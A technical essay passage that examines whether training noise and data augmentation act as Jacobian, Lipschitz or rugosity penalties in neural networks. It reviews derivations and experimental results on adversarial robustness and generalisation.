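These runs are the best direct evidence for the equivalence, and they go beyond Bishop's theorem, which concerned only the minimum. Camuto and colleagues inferred that the two kinds of training follow almost identical paths through weight space. That claim is somewhat stronger than their measurements support, because networks with quite different weights can have the same test loss and trace. They also reported that the explicit penalty improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, less than noise did. The networks were small, mostly with two hidden layers.

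They also tested the trained networks on images with random noise added. The networks trained with noise in all layers and those trained with $R$ lost accuracy most slowly as the noise grew. This test did not involve an attacker, and a penalty averaged over directions and training points does not by itself limit the worst case.

### Larger models and other kinds of noise

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have applied the same derivation in new settings. *PRISM* (2026) considers Gaussian noise on a large language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words or parts of words. To second order, the noise adds a term proportional to its variance and to the trace of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those vectors. This matches the stage of Bishop's argument before the curvature term drops out, so the added term need not be positive. Turning it into a penalty on the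 Jacobian would require further assumptions.

The noise need not be equally strong in all directions. The recordings in the brain-to-speech work contain artefacts from the body, which are much stronger along some directions than others. If the added noise has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the slope penalty for squared error becomes $\mathrm{Tr}(J \Sigma J^{\mathsf T})$, which suppresses sensitivity mostly along directions where the noise has high variance. A designer can thus choose which changes the model should learn to ignore. However, an attacker may choose a direction in which the training noise was weak.

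Noise with a non-zero mean departs further from the theory. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) analyses impulse noise, which replaces randomly selected pixels. The average corrupted image differs from the clean one, so the expansion keeps a first-order term, the gradient of the loss multiplied by the average change to the image. The paper bounds this term by a product involving the size of the gradient and interprets the result as a form of Jacobian regularisation. This interpretation is questionable because the term can be negative and training lowers the term, not the bound.

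*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) shows that, in two-layer networks, the gradient for the first layer's weights consists mainly of two simple components, one aligned with the prediction errors and the other with the dominant direction in the data. Input noise can strengthen the component aligned with the errors, while a Jacobian penalty can strengthen the other. This difference is not evidence against the equivalence, because the paper's Jacobian penalty acts on the inner weights and is not the penalty that input noise induces.

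No one seems to have published a direct comparison on a large modern model, with noise in one run and the matching penalty in another, so the evidence that the penalty reproduces the course of noisy training still comes from small networks. One likely reason for the missing comparison is that the exact Jacobian penalty needs a separate gradient for every output, and a language model has an output for each of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. Adding noise to a training example, by contrast, takes almost no computation.

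## Whether the noise penalty limits the Lipschitz constant

A penalty on a function's Jacobian does not always limit its Lipschitz constant, although a small value of either means that the function changes slowly. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) argues in an appendix that training a function to give similar outputs at $x$ and $x + \epsilon$ penalises the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) "and ultimately the Lipschitz constant". If so, training noise would provide what a certified radius requires. The inference from the Jacobian to the Lipschitz constant is valid for a linear model with one output. For neural networks it has two gaps, one concerning where the penalty measures the slope and the other concerning the direction.

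### The case for the claim

For linear regression, it is exactly true that the noise penalty limits the Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant of $w \cdot x$ is $\lVert w \rVert$, so the noise penalty $s^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$ penalises its square.

Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, made a similar argument for a large network. BERT is a language model that researchers adapt to new tasks by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small labelled dataset. The method adds Gaussian noise to the features entering a chosen layer and penalises the squared distance between the outputs with and without the noise, for that layer and all later ones. For a given noise vector, making this distance small is the same as making the ratio

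$$\frac{\lVert f(x + \epsilon) - f(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert \epsilon \rVert^2}$$

small. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value that the square root of this ratio can take, so they described the method as minimising the Lipschitz constant in a region around $x$.

Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of BERT with 25 random seeds on each of four tasks, all with fewer than 10,000 training examples. Mean accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 70.1% to 73.3%. Mean scores on the other three tasks rose by between 0.9 and 2.8 points, and scores varied less between seeds on all four. They also injected noise into fine-tuned models and found that the more accurate ones usually had less sensitive top layers. These results are good evidence that insensitivity to noise is associated with better fine-tuning, but the experiments measured accuracy and response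 to random noise, not a Lipschitz constant.

The method also differs slightly from training on noisy inputs because it compares the noisy output with the model's own clean output instead of the label. Its penalty is therefore an average of squares and cannot be negative, whereas ordinary training noise can lower the expected error because of the curvature term in Bishop's derivation.

Even for the explicit penalty, the argument from the ratio is incomplete. The Lipschitz constant bounds the ratio for all pairs of points in the region, but each noise vector samples only one pair. The average over random pairs can be low even when the ratio is high for a pair that random noise almost never produces.

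### An average over training points

Consider a function that is 0 up to $x = 0.495$, rises in a straight line to 1 at $x = 0.505$, and stays at 1. Its Lipschitz constant is $1/0.01 = 100$. Suppose the training set has only two examples, an input of 0 with label 0 and an input of 1 with label 1. The function fits both examples and has zero slope at each, so its Jacobian penalty is zero. The straight line $f(x) = x$ also fits both examples and has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, but its penalty is $s^2$. The penalty is therefore lower for the function whose Lipschitz constant is 100 times larger.

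The same problem occurs with real noise, without the Taylor approximation. With $s = 0.1$, the noise has to exceed about five standard deviations to carry a training input across the rise, so the steep function's expected squared error is about 0.0000003, compared with 0.01 for the straight line.

Stronger noise does discourage the steep rise. The ideal function under noise, the weighted average from kernel regression, is steepest at the midpoint between these two examples, where its slope is $1/(4s^2)$, so its Lipschitz constant falls from 25 at $s = 0.1$ to 1 at $s = 0.5$. But at $s = 0.1$, the function with slope 100 has an expected error within a millionth of the best possible, so the training objective barely penalises the excess slope.

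A high Lipschitz constant doesn't always make a classifier vulnerable. If the predicted class changes where the output crosses 0.5, both functions have their decision boundary at $x = 0.5$, and an attacker has to move either training input by 0.5 to change its class. The output at each training input is 0.5 away from the threshold, so the Lipschitz constant guarantees a radius of 0.5 for the straight line but only $0.5/100 = 0.005$ for the steep function. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) argue in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply between classes, so its global Lipschitz constant would mostly reflect the gaps between classes. A steep rise is dangerous when it is close to inputs that the model will receive, and zero slope at the training points cannot rule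 that out.

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, place the noise penalty in a family of three. Tikhonov regularisation, which they equate with training noise, penalises the average *squared* slope. Total variation regularisation penalises the average slope, and Lipschitz regularisation the maximum slope. If we average over the whole interval from 0 to 1 and not just its endpoints, the two functions above compare as follows:

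| Quantity | Straight line | Steep rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average slope (total variation) | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared slope (Tikhonov) | 1 | 100 |
| Maximum slope (Lipschitz constant) | 1 | 100 |

Total variation is the same for a gradual rise and a sudden one, because it measures only how far the function rises. The squared penalty increases with steepness, so noise would strongly discourage the steep rise if the training data covered the interval evenly. But the penalty also depends on how much of the interval is steep. A rise of only 0.01 at the same slope of 100 would contribute 1 to the average squared slope, although the maximum slope would remain 100. In high dimensions, no realistic training set covers the space, so Finlay and colleagues warn that even the largest gradient found at the training points can be "a gross underestimate" of the Lipschitz constant.

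### Random directions and the worst direction

The second gap appears at a single input. A network with several outputs stretches a small input change by different amounts in different directions. The stretching factors along a suitable set of perpendicular directions are the singular values of the Jacobian, and the largest is the spectral norm. To first order, the spectral norm determines how far an attacker can move the outputs when the Euclidean size of the input change is limited. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all the singular values, so the noise penalty also counts stretching in directions the attacker would never choose.

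The two norms can rank networks differently. Suppose that at some input one network has singular values 3 and 0, and another has 2.5 and 2.5. The squared Frobenius norms are 9 and 12.5, so noise favours the first network. But the attacker can move the outputs further in that network, by 3 per unit of input change instead of 2.5. Roth and colleagues expected Frobenius penalties to protect less well than spectral ones for this reason, though a Frobenius penalty was not among the training methods they compared. (They describe the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values. It is actually the square root of the sum of their squares, but this doesn't affect their argument.)

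*Unrolled gradients in disguise* moves from one norm to the other by arguing that each bounds the other up to a constant factor. That is true, but two quantities can bound each other without having the same minimum, as the example above shows. The Frobenius norm can exceed the spectral norm by a factor of at most the square root of the number of non-zero singular values. This factor is at most 3.2 for a classifier with ten classes, but could be much larger for a function with thousands of inputs and outputs. The bound in the other direction is more helpful to the Lipschitz claim. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so a small penalty at a point does limit the worst-case effect of very small changes there.

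For a single linear score $w \cdot x$ the two norms are equal, yet random noise is still a much weaker test than an attack. By a lemma that Roth and colleagues prove, the worst change of Euclidean length $r$ points along $w$ and moves the score by $r \lVert w \rVert$. A random change of the same length divides its squared length evenly, on average, among $d$ perpendicular directions, and only one of these is the direction of $w$. The average squared movement is therefore $r^2 \lVert w \rVert^2 / d$, and a typical movement is

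$$\frac{r \lVert w \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The worst-case change to an input moves the score about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as random noise of the same size. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3{,}072$, so the factor is about 55.

With $\lVert w \rVert = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, for example, the noise has a length of about 5.5 but typically moves the score by only 0.1. An attacker can move the score by the same amount with a change of length 0.1. If the attacker's change is instead limited separately for each pixel value, the worst change shifts every value by the full limit in the direction of its weight's sign. With a limit of 0.03 and weights of equal size, this moves the score by about 1.7, far more than the much longer random noise does.

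At least for this linear score, noise penalises the right quantity, since $\lVert w \rVert$ determines both the random and the worst-case movement. The factor of 55 only makes the penalty weak for the amount of noise. A designer can compensate by raising the noise's standard deviation to $s = r$ in every coordinate, which moves the score as far as an attack of length $r$ would. A neural network, however, is not linear. Matching an attack of length 0.5 takes noise of length about 28, which would obscure much of an image whose values run from 0 to 1. With noise that large, there is little reason to expect the Taylor series behind the Jacobian penalty to describe the network.

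### Penalties aimed at the worst case

Adversarial training addresses the problem of direction by replacing random noise with the worst change that an attack can find. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, worked out the corresponding penalty for attacks that take a single step. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss at input $x$, and let the attack take a step of size $\varepsilon$ in direction $v$. Then

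$$\ell(x + \varepsilon v) = \ell(x) + \varepsilon\, v \cdot \nabla \ell(x) + \text{terms of order } \varepsilon^2.$$

For random noise, the middle term averages to zero, which leaves only effects of order $s^2$ and smaller. The attacker instead chooses the direction that raises the loss most, so the middle term becomes $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla \ell(x) \rVert_*$. The star denotes the norm that matches the attacker's limit, which is the Euclidean length of the gradient when the limit is on Euclidean distance and the sum of the gradient's absolute entries when the limit is on each coordinate.

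Averaged over the data, this is a total variation penalty on the loss. Adversarial training of this kind gets the direction right, to first order, but is still an average over training points. To control the maximum as well, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi added a separate Lipschitz term, so that training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x)\big] + \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla \ell(x) \rVert_*\big] + \lambda \max_x \lVert \nabla \ell(x) \rVert_*.$$

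In practice they took the maximum over each small batch of training examples. They then attacked the trained networks and recorded the largest gradients on the test images. For a 34-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the results were:

| Training method | Median distance of a successful attack | Error under attack at distance 0.1 | Largest gradient of the loss | Largest gradient norm of the model |
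| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.09 | 54.0% | 85.2 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial, limit on each pixel value | 0.18 | 24.6% | 35.8 | 6.3 |
| Adversarial, limit on Euclidean distance | 0.30 | 13.5% | 32.1 | 5.2 |
| As above, with Lipschitz term and tanh layer | 0.56 | 12.1% | 9.2 | 1.3 |

Adversarial training alone cut the model's largest gradient by more than half, even though in theory it penalises only an average. This is modest evidence that a penalty on an average, such as the one from training noise, can also lower the maximum in practice. The Lipschitz term apparently lowered the largest gradient much further, but that network also had an extra layer that squashed its scores, so the comparison does not isolate the term's effect. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the largest gradient was a less reliable guide to robustness. Adversarial training with the Euclidean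 limit produced a larger maximum gradient of the loss than training with the limit on each pixel value (44.8 against 34.6), but a slightly lower error under attack (53.8% against 56.3%).

These maxima are only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, since the slope could be greater between the test images. Multiplying the norms of all the weight matrices gives an upper bound, but for the networks that Finlay and colleagues studied, this was between $10^{12}$ and $10^{23}$. The true constants could lie almost anywhere between the two bounds, which makes claims about the Lipschitz constant of a deep network hard to check.

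Roth and colleagues also analysed the iterative attacks that stronger forms of adversarial training use, which repeatedly compute a gradient and move the input. They showed that each round resembles a step of the power method, which finds a matrix's largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. For example, if a Jacobian stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, one round takes the direction $(1, 1)$ to $(9, 1)$ and the next takes it to $(81, 1)$, which is almost entirely along the first coordinate. A single step may stop well short of the worst direction, and Roth and colleagues use this to explain why training against single-step attacks often fails to protect against iterative ones.

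"Adversarial Training Is a Form of Data-Dependent Operator Norm Regularization" proves that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of the Jacobian at the training points. The operator norm is the most the Jacobian can stretch an input change, given how input and output changes are measured. It is the spectral norm when both are measured by Euclidean length. The proof requires a ReLU network that is exactly linear over the range of perturbations allowed to the attacker, and an attack whose step size tends to infinity. It also requires the attack loss to measure the distance between the network's scores for the clean and perturbed inputs, which ordinary cross-entropy does not do. In the paper's experiments, however, adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear over the distances used in training, so the equivalence may hold approximately in practice.

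On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues compared adversarial training with two explicit penalties, tuned so that clean accuracy matched across the three methods. Penalising the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the training points gave about the same robust accuracy against a ten-step attack as adversarial training. The other penalty, on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, lowered an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but it left the Jacobian's singular values at the test images almost unchanged and added little robustness.

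A penalty on the global Lipschitz bound was therefore the least effective of the three, at least at that strength. The two successful methods acted mainly near the data. They enlarged the regions around test images where the network is linear, but not those around random points elsewhere. The noise penalty also acts at the training points, but it has the wrong norm for a worst-case attack. Although the penalty on the weight matrices has a worst-case norm, much of its effect is on parts of the input space that contain no images.

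### Measured Lipschitz constants

Luo's thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, tracks a Lipschitz bound, the product of the layers' largest singular values, through training and includes experiments with noise. But the noise is added to the gradients that update the weights rather than to the inputs, so it changes the weights directly, whatever the network's slope is.

One experiment trained a small network on the MNIST digits with each gradient multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho}$, plus noise multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - \rho}$. The noise was Gaussian in one version, uniform in another, and zero in the third. The Lipschitz constant fell steadily as $\rho$ fell. Lowering $\rho$ increases any added noise, but it also shrinks the useful part of every update, even in the version with no noise. In the thesis's approximation, the smaller gradients account for the fall and the effect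 of the added noise is negligible. The thesis gives a similar explanation for why the Lipschitz constant fell as more of the training labels were replaced at random.

According to the thesis, the natural randomness in gradients, which arises because each update uses only a small batch of examples, instead pushes the bound up. This happens because random steps lengthen a weight vector on average. For example, the vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5. Steps of length 1 forwards and backwards along it give lengths of 6 and 4, which average to 5, but a sideways step of length 1 in either direction gives $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. In a run of 344,370 steps on CIFAR-10, this upward effect was typically about ten times weaker than the effect of the average gradient, but it persisted throughout training.

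Another experiment in the thesis did change the inputs, by training networks on CIFAR-10 images with fine detail above various cutoff frequencies removed. Networks trained on images with more fine detail tended to have larger Lipschitz constants, measured both by the largest gradient on 500 validation images and by the product of singular values. This is relevant to preprocessing that smooths the training images, but it doesn't predict the effect of Gaussian noise. The noise adds fine detail, which might increase the Lipschitz constant, but that detail carries no information about the label, so the network may learn to ignore it.

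*Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) concludes that a network's effective Lipschitz constant grows with the amplitude of the input noise. This seems to contradict the Lipschitz claim, but the calculation is for a network with fixed weights, and training with noise could still produce a flatter function. For the fixed function $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, changing the input by $\delta$ changes the output by $(2 + \delta)\delta$, so the ratio of output change to input change rises with larger positive $\delta$ because the curve gets steeper.

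### How much of the claim holds

A limited form of the Lipschitz claim follows from the Jacobian penalty. Suppose noisy training has reduced the Jacobian's average squared Frobenius norm over the training points to 1. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so at most 4% of those points can have a spectral norm above 5, because a larger share would push the average above $0.04 \times 25 = 1$. The spectral norm at a point is the network's Lipschitz constant in a very small region around it. Training noise can therefore reasonably count as a *local* Lipschitz regulariser on average, wherever the Jacobian penalty describes its effect well.

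That guarantee does not cover the remaining 4% of the training points or any input between training points, so it cannot provide a certified radius. Except in special cases such as the linear model, it is wrong to call training noise a Lipschitz constraint without the words "local" and "average". Noise might still lower the global constant in practice, as adversarial training lowered the largest measured gradients. Testing this would require training the same network with and without input noise, then comparing the two versions on the steepest slopes that a search can find and on a proven upper bound. The bound would have to be far tighter than the product of the weight norms, which is too loose to reveal much about either network.

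## Data augmentation as regularisation or as more data

Adding Gaussian noise to the training examples is the simplest kind of data augmentation. Other kinds use transformations based on knowledge of the subject, such as shifting or mirroring a photograph. Some researchers treat augmentation as a regulariser like weight decay, while others think it works by supplying more training data. Both groups agree that it helps models generalise, so it is regularisation in the broad sense on either view. They disagree about whether it is *explicit* regularisation, and therefore about how closely it resembles a penalty.

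### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, listed data augmentation as an explicit regulariser alongside weight decay and dropout. They did not formally define the term, but contrasted these techniques with parts of training that regularise as a side effect, such as the optimisation algorithm. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, their Inception v3 network classified 59.80% of test images correctly with none of the three techniques, 67.18% with weight decay alone and 72.95% with augmentation alone. Because the network did far better than chance without any of them, they concluded that explicit regularisation helps generalisation but is not necessary for it.

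In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, Hernández-García and König object to this grouping. They define explicit regularisers as techniques "specifically and solely designed to constrain the effective capacity" of a model, which are easy to add or remove. Effective capacity is the range of functions that training can reach. Implicit regularisation is any reduction in overfitting that comes from the architecture, the data or the learning algorithm without that specific purpose. On these definitions augmentation is implicit, because it uses knowledge of the domain to create examples and, they argue, does not change the model's capacity.

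They support the distinction with a standard result from learning theory. With probability $1 - \delta$, the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on $n$ training examples is at most

$$\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of functions available to the model, and its Rademacher complexity $\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H})$ measures how well the best function in $\mathcal{H}$ can match random labels. Weight decay and dropout are meant to shrink $\mathcal{H}$, whereas augmentation resembles an increase in $n$. Four times as many independent examples would halve the second term, but rotated copies of one photograph are not independent, and Hernández-García and König concede that augmentation does not strictly increase $n$.

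The bound is also a poor guide to large networks. Zhang and colleagues gave the ImageNet training images random labels, and Inception v3 still learned 95.20% of them. A network that can fit random labels has close to the maximum complexity, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. With weight decay and dropout, the network still learned 91.18% of the random labels, so at ordinary strengths these regularisers did little to limit what it could fit. None of the tabulated random-label runs used augmentation, so they don't show whether it would have limited the network more.

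In his doctoral thesis, *Data augmentation and image understanding*, Hernández-García (2020) revised the definitions. He defined explicit regularisation as any technique that reduces *representational* capacity, the set of functions the model could compute with some choice of weights. Any other technique that reduces overfitting is implicit regularisation, even if it limits the functions that training reaches. This position is more defensible because augmentation does discourage some functions, such as those that classify a photograph and its mirror image differently.

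### Gaussian noise as a test case

Gaussian noise is hard to classify under either version of the definition. Suppose someone adds it to the inputs only to reduce overfitting, without using any knowledge of the domain. Like weight decay, it is easy to remove and has no other purpose. Under both definitions it counts as implicit because it is augmentation, but by Bishop's result it has approximately the same effect as a penalty on the Jacobian, which would presumably count as explicit.

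In the earlier regression example with labels $t = 3x$, noise halved the slope to 1.5 when the inputs varied little. The equivalent penalty would do the same, as would a hard limit of 1.5 on the slope. Only the hard limit removes the function $3x$ from the set of available functions. The penalty and the noise leave it available but give it a higher training objective than $1.5x$.

On a strict reading of the thesis, then, even weight decay, its leading example of explicit regularisation, would not be explicit. Weight decay could still count as explicit because penalising the weights is equivalent to confining them to a region, as Zhang and colleagues also point out. But in this regression the noise is equivalent to the same constraint, so it would have to count as explicit too. Dropout causes a similar difficulty, because the finished network normally uses all its units, and Hernández-García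 himself cites work that interprets dropout as augmentation without domain knowledge.

Hernández-García accepts that some explicit regularisers are approximately equivalent to noise, but denies that this makes domain-specific augmentation explicit. He is right that the inference would be invalid. A result about Gaussian noise does not establish anything about rotations, which need a derivation of their own. (Both the paper and the thesis also describe Bishop's penalty as weight decay, which is correct only for linear models.)

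### Augmentation compared with weight decay and dropout

Hernández-García and König trained three convolutional networks, called All-CNN, WRN and DenseNet, on ImageNet and on the smaller CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections. DenseNet was not part of the ImageNet runs, so there were eight combinations of network and dataset. They trained each combination with and without weight decay and dropout, at three levels of augmentation. The light level used horizontal flips and shifts of up to 10% of the image size. The heavier level added rotation, scaling, shearing and changes of contrast and brightness, plus random crops on ImageNet. The average gains over a model with neither augmentation nor the two regularisers were:

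| Augmentation | Without weight decay and dropout | With weight decay and dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Baseline | 3.02% |
| Light | 8.46% | 7.88% |
| Heavier | 8.68% | 7.92% |

These are relative gains. On CIFAR-10, for example, light augmentation raised WRN's accuracy from 89.56% to 94.71%, an increase of about 5 percentage points, or between 5% and 6% in relative terms.

The average of 3.02% excludes one run, in which WRN on ImageNet did 6.22% worse than the baseline when weight decay and dropout were on and augmentation was off. Including it would lower the average to about 1.9%, so the exclusion made the regularisers look better and worked against the paper's own conclusion.

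The test may also have favoured augmentation. The experimenters classified each test image by averaging the network's predictions over ten randomly shifted and flipped copies. Networks trained on such copies were better suited to this than the baseline.

With augmentation on, weight decay and dropout gave no further gain on average. In the thesis, Hernández-García reports that augmentation alone beat all three together in 9 of 16 comparisons, with $P = 0.022$ for the average difference. The comparisons share networks and datasets, so the P value probably overstates the certainty. The networks also kept training settings their designers had chosen for use with weight decay and dropout, which should have put the runs without them at a disadvantage.

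A later version of *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* calls weight decay and dropout superfluous when there is enough implicit regularisation. The ImageNet results of Zhang and colleagues count against this as a general rule, since adding both regularisers to augmentation raised Inception v3's accuracy from 72.95% to 77.84%. But on CIFAR-10, their smaller Inception network trained with random crops did about equally well with weight decay (89.05%) and without it (89.31%).

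The reduced-data results are also more mixed than the paper suggests. With 10% of the training data and no augmentation, Hernández-García and König judged that weight decay and dropout did not help or even did harm, because models trained with them kept, on average, no more of their full-data accuracy than models trained without them. But their detailed CIFAR results for All-CNN and WRN show the regularised models ahead in all four cases, by 6 to 10 percentage points. With heavier augmentation, the models without weight decay and dropout led by 1 to 3 points.

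The experiment is good evidence that augmentation is useful, and often more useful than two popular regularisers. It cannot show how to classify augmentation, because augmentation could outperform weight decay either as a stronger regulariser or as a source of data. The overlap between the gains is equally ambiguous, because a model gains less from regularisation if it already has more data or another strong regulariser.

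The sizes of the trained weights are more informative. In a WRN trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout, adding weight decay reduced the norm of the weights from 153.3 to 101.4. Without either regulariser, light augmentation raised the norm from 139.0 to 153.6, and heavier augmentation raised it to 170.4. Augmentation is therefore not equivalent to weight decay, although it might still penalise something other than the size of the weights.

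### The penalty in an average over transformations

Kukačka and colleagues describe augmentation as replacing the training set with a new distribution built around the original examples. With Gaussian noise, the neighbourhood of an example extends in every direction, while gradually rotating an image traces a curve through the space of images. The network has to give the same answer throughout each neighbourhood, and we can write this requirement as a penalty.

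Consider horizontal flips, and let $x'$ be the mirror image of $x$. Training on both with the same label $t$ gives an average squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) - t\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x') - t\big)^2 = \big(\bar f(x) - t\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\big(f(x) - f(x')\big)^2,$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the average of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.5 and the label is 1, the two errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. On the right-hand side, the average output of 0.7 has an error of 0.09, and the disagreement between the two outputs adds 0.04.

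The left-hand side is the error on a dataset twice as large, and the right-hand side is an error plus a penalty that does not contain the label. Augmentation is therefore both more data and a penalty, because the two sides are the same loss written in different ways. Unlike Bishop's approximation, this equation is exact however much the transformation changes the image. But as in the corresponding equation for noise, its error term is the error of $\bar f$, not of $f$.

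The same holds for cross-entropy. For class scores $z_k$, that loss is $-z_t + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and the label appears only in the first term. Averaging over a set of transformations gives the loss at the average scores $\bar z$, plus

$$\operatorname{average}\Big[\log \sum_k e^{z_k}\Big] - \log \sum_k e^{\bar z_k}.$$

This extra term does not depend on the label either. It is never negative, because the log-sum function is convex, and it is zero if the transformations leave the scores unchanged.

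If the transformations form a group, averaging over them also makes the function exactly invariant. A group includes doing nothing, the reverse of each transformation, and every combination of its members. Flips form a group because flipping twice restores the image, so $\bar f$ is the same for $x$ and $x'$. Rotations of up to 22.5 degrees do not, because two in a row can exceed the limit. For a group, a model flexible enough to represent $\bar f$ can always lower its augmented squared error by replacing $f$ with $\bar f$.

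Averaging can also reduce variance, a benefit named in the title of Chen, Dobriban and Lee's *Invariance reduces variance*, which LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019) cite in *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation*. A network's outputs on a photograph and its mirror image both depend on which examples were in the training set. If the two outputs vary equally from one training set to another, their average varies no more than either, and it varies less unless they are perfectly correlated. Regularisation traditionally aims to reduce this dependence on the training sample, and here the reduction comes from knowing that flipping leaves the label unchanged.

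### The directions that the penalty covers

For small, continuous transformations, the penalty reduces to a condition on the Jacobian. Let $T_a(x)$ be the image after a transformation of amount $a$, such as a rotation by a small angle, and let $v$ be the direction in which the pixel values start to move as $a$ increases from zero. The output then changes at the rate $J_f(x)\,v$. If $a$ is random with mean zero and variance $s^2$, Bishop's argument applies with $a$ as the only input, and the slope penalty is

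$$s^2 \lVert J_f(x)\, v \rVert^2.$$

A curvature term appears again and drops out under the same conditions as before. Tangent prop imposes the penalty directly. Noise confined to the direction $v$ gives the same penalty, so the penalty does not restrict the slope in directions perpendicular to $v$.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the network computes the score $50x_1 - 50x_2$. Changing the brightness adds the same amount to both pixels, so $v = (1, 1)$ and the score does not change. Augmentation with brightness changes therefore adds no penalty. Yet raising the first pixel by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 increases the score by 1.

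The heavier augmentation scheme of Hernández-García and König has eight continuous settings: two shifts, two scales, rotation, shear, contrast and brightness. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so to first order the penalty covers at most eight of 3,072 perpendicular directions at each training image, while Gaussian noise covers all of them.

Flip augmentation does not limit the score's slope in any direction. A flip usually moves an image a long way in pixel space, and the penalty depends only on the difference between the scores of the image and its mirror image. Multiplying a flip-invariant score by a thousand keeps it flip-invariant but makes its derivatives a thousand times larger. In the two-pixel case, the score $50x_1 + 50x_2$ is invariant to flips, but raising both pixels by 0.01 changes it by 1.

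Shifts and crops leave similar gaps. Suppose a feature adds up the absolute differences between horizontally adjacent pixels in a 32-by-32 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1. Flipping the image leaves this sum unchanged, and shifting or cropping changes it only through what enters or leaves at the edges. The sum is zero for a uniform image and 32 for an image with one sharp black-to-white edge running from top to bottom. If an attacker alternately raises and lowers the columns of the uniform image by 0.01, each of the 992 differences becomes 0.02 and the sum rises to about 20. Training with shifts, crops or flips would do little to penalise a network for relying on such a feature.

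### The rugosity penalty

LeJeune and colleagues proposed that augmentation penalises roughness, which they call rugosity. Their analysis concerns networks built from ReLUs or similar units. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes $f(x) = A[x]\,x + b[x]$, where the slope $A[x]$ and the offset $b[x]$ are constant within each region. If $u_{ij}$ is the difference between training image $x_i$ and its $j$th transformed copy, the penalty is

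$$\hat C(f) = \sum_i \sum_j \big\lVert A[x_i + u_{ij}] - A[x_i] \big\rVert.$$

Rugosity measures how much a function's slope changes between an image and its transformed copies. Its general form uses second derivatives along the surface on which realistic images are assumed to lie. It is zero for any function that is a straight line or flat plane along that surface, even a steep one such as $1000x$, so low rugosity does not imply low sensitivity.

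Their theorem bounds the augmented loss by the ordinary loss plus a multiple of $\hat C(f)$, a similar sum for the offsets, and a term proportional to $K\varepsilon$, where $K$ is the network's Lipschitz constant and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between an image and a copy. This only weakly supports the idea that augmentation penalises rugosity, because training to lower the augmented loss need not lower every term in an upper bound on it. The bound also holds without the two sums, because moving an image by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $K\varepsilon$, so the last term already covers the whole increase in the loss.

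The case for rugosity therefore rests on experiments. LeJeune and colleagues trained a residual network (ResNet) and a plain convolutional network (CNN) with and without shifts of up to four pixels and horizontal flips, although their theory covers only small, continuous changes and so leaves out flips. On the test images they measured rugosity and the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian:

| Network and dataset | Rugosity, without → with augmentation | Jacobian norm, without → with | Test accuracy, without → with |
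| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.20 → 0.016 | 23.7 → 17.8 | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 0.09 → 0.01 | 47.8 → 56.5 | 93.9% → 94.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 → 0.12 | 105.4 → 107.8 | 84.9% → 91.0% |
| CNN, MNIST | 0.036 → 0.074 | 33.2 → 6.83 | 99.6% → 99.6% |
| CNN, SVHN | 0.022 → 0.019 | 63.3 → 103.2 | 95.6% → 95.5% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 102.0 → 138.0 | 87.4% → 91.7% |

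Augmentation clearly lowered rugosity in the ResNets, but not in the CNNs. On CIFAR-10 the CNN's accuracy rose by more than four points while its rugosity hardly changed, so lower rugosity cannot be the general reason augmentation helps.

They also added $\hat C(f)$ to the loss as an explicit penalty, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Rugosity fell and the network still fitted its training data, but test accuracy did not improve, and stronger penalties made it worse. Camuto and colleagues, who studied training noise, had found that an explicit penalty closely reproduced the runs trained with noise. The rugosity penalty did not reproduce the benefit of augmentation, so it describes at best part of what augmentation does.

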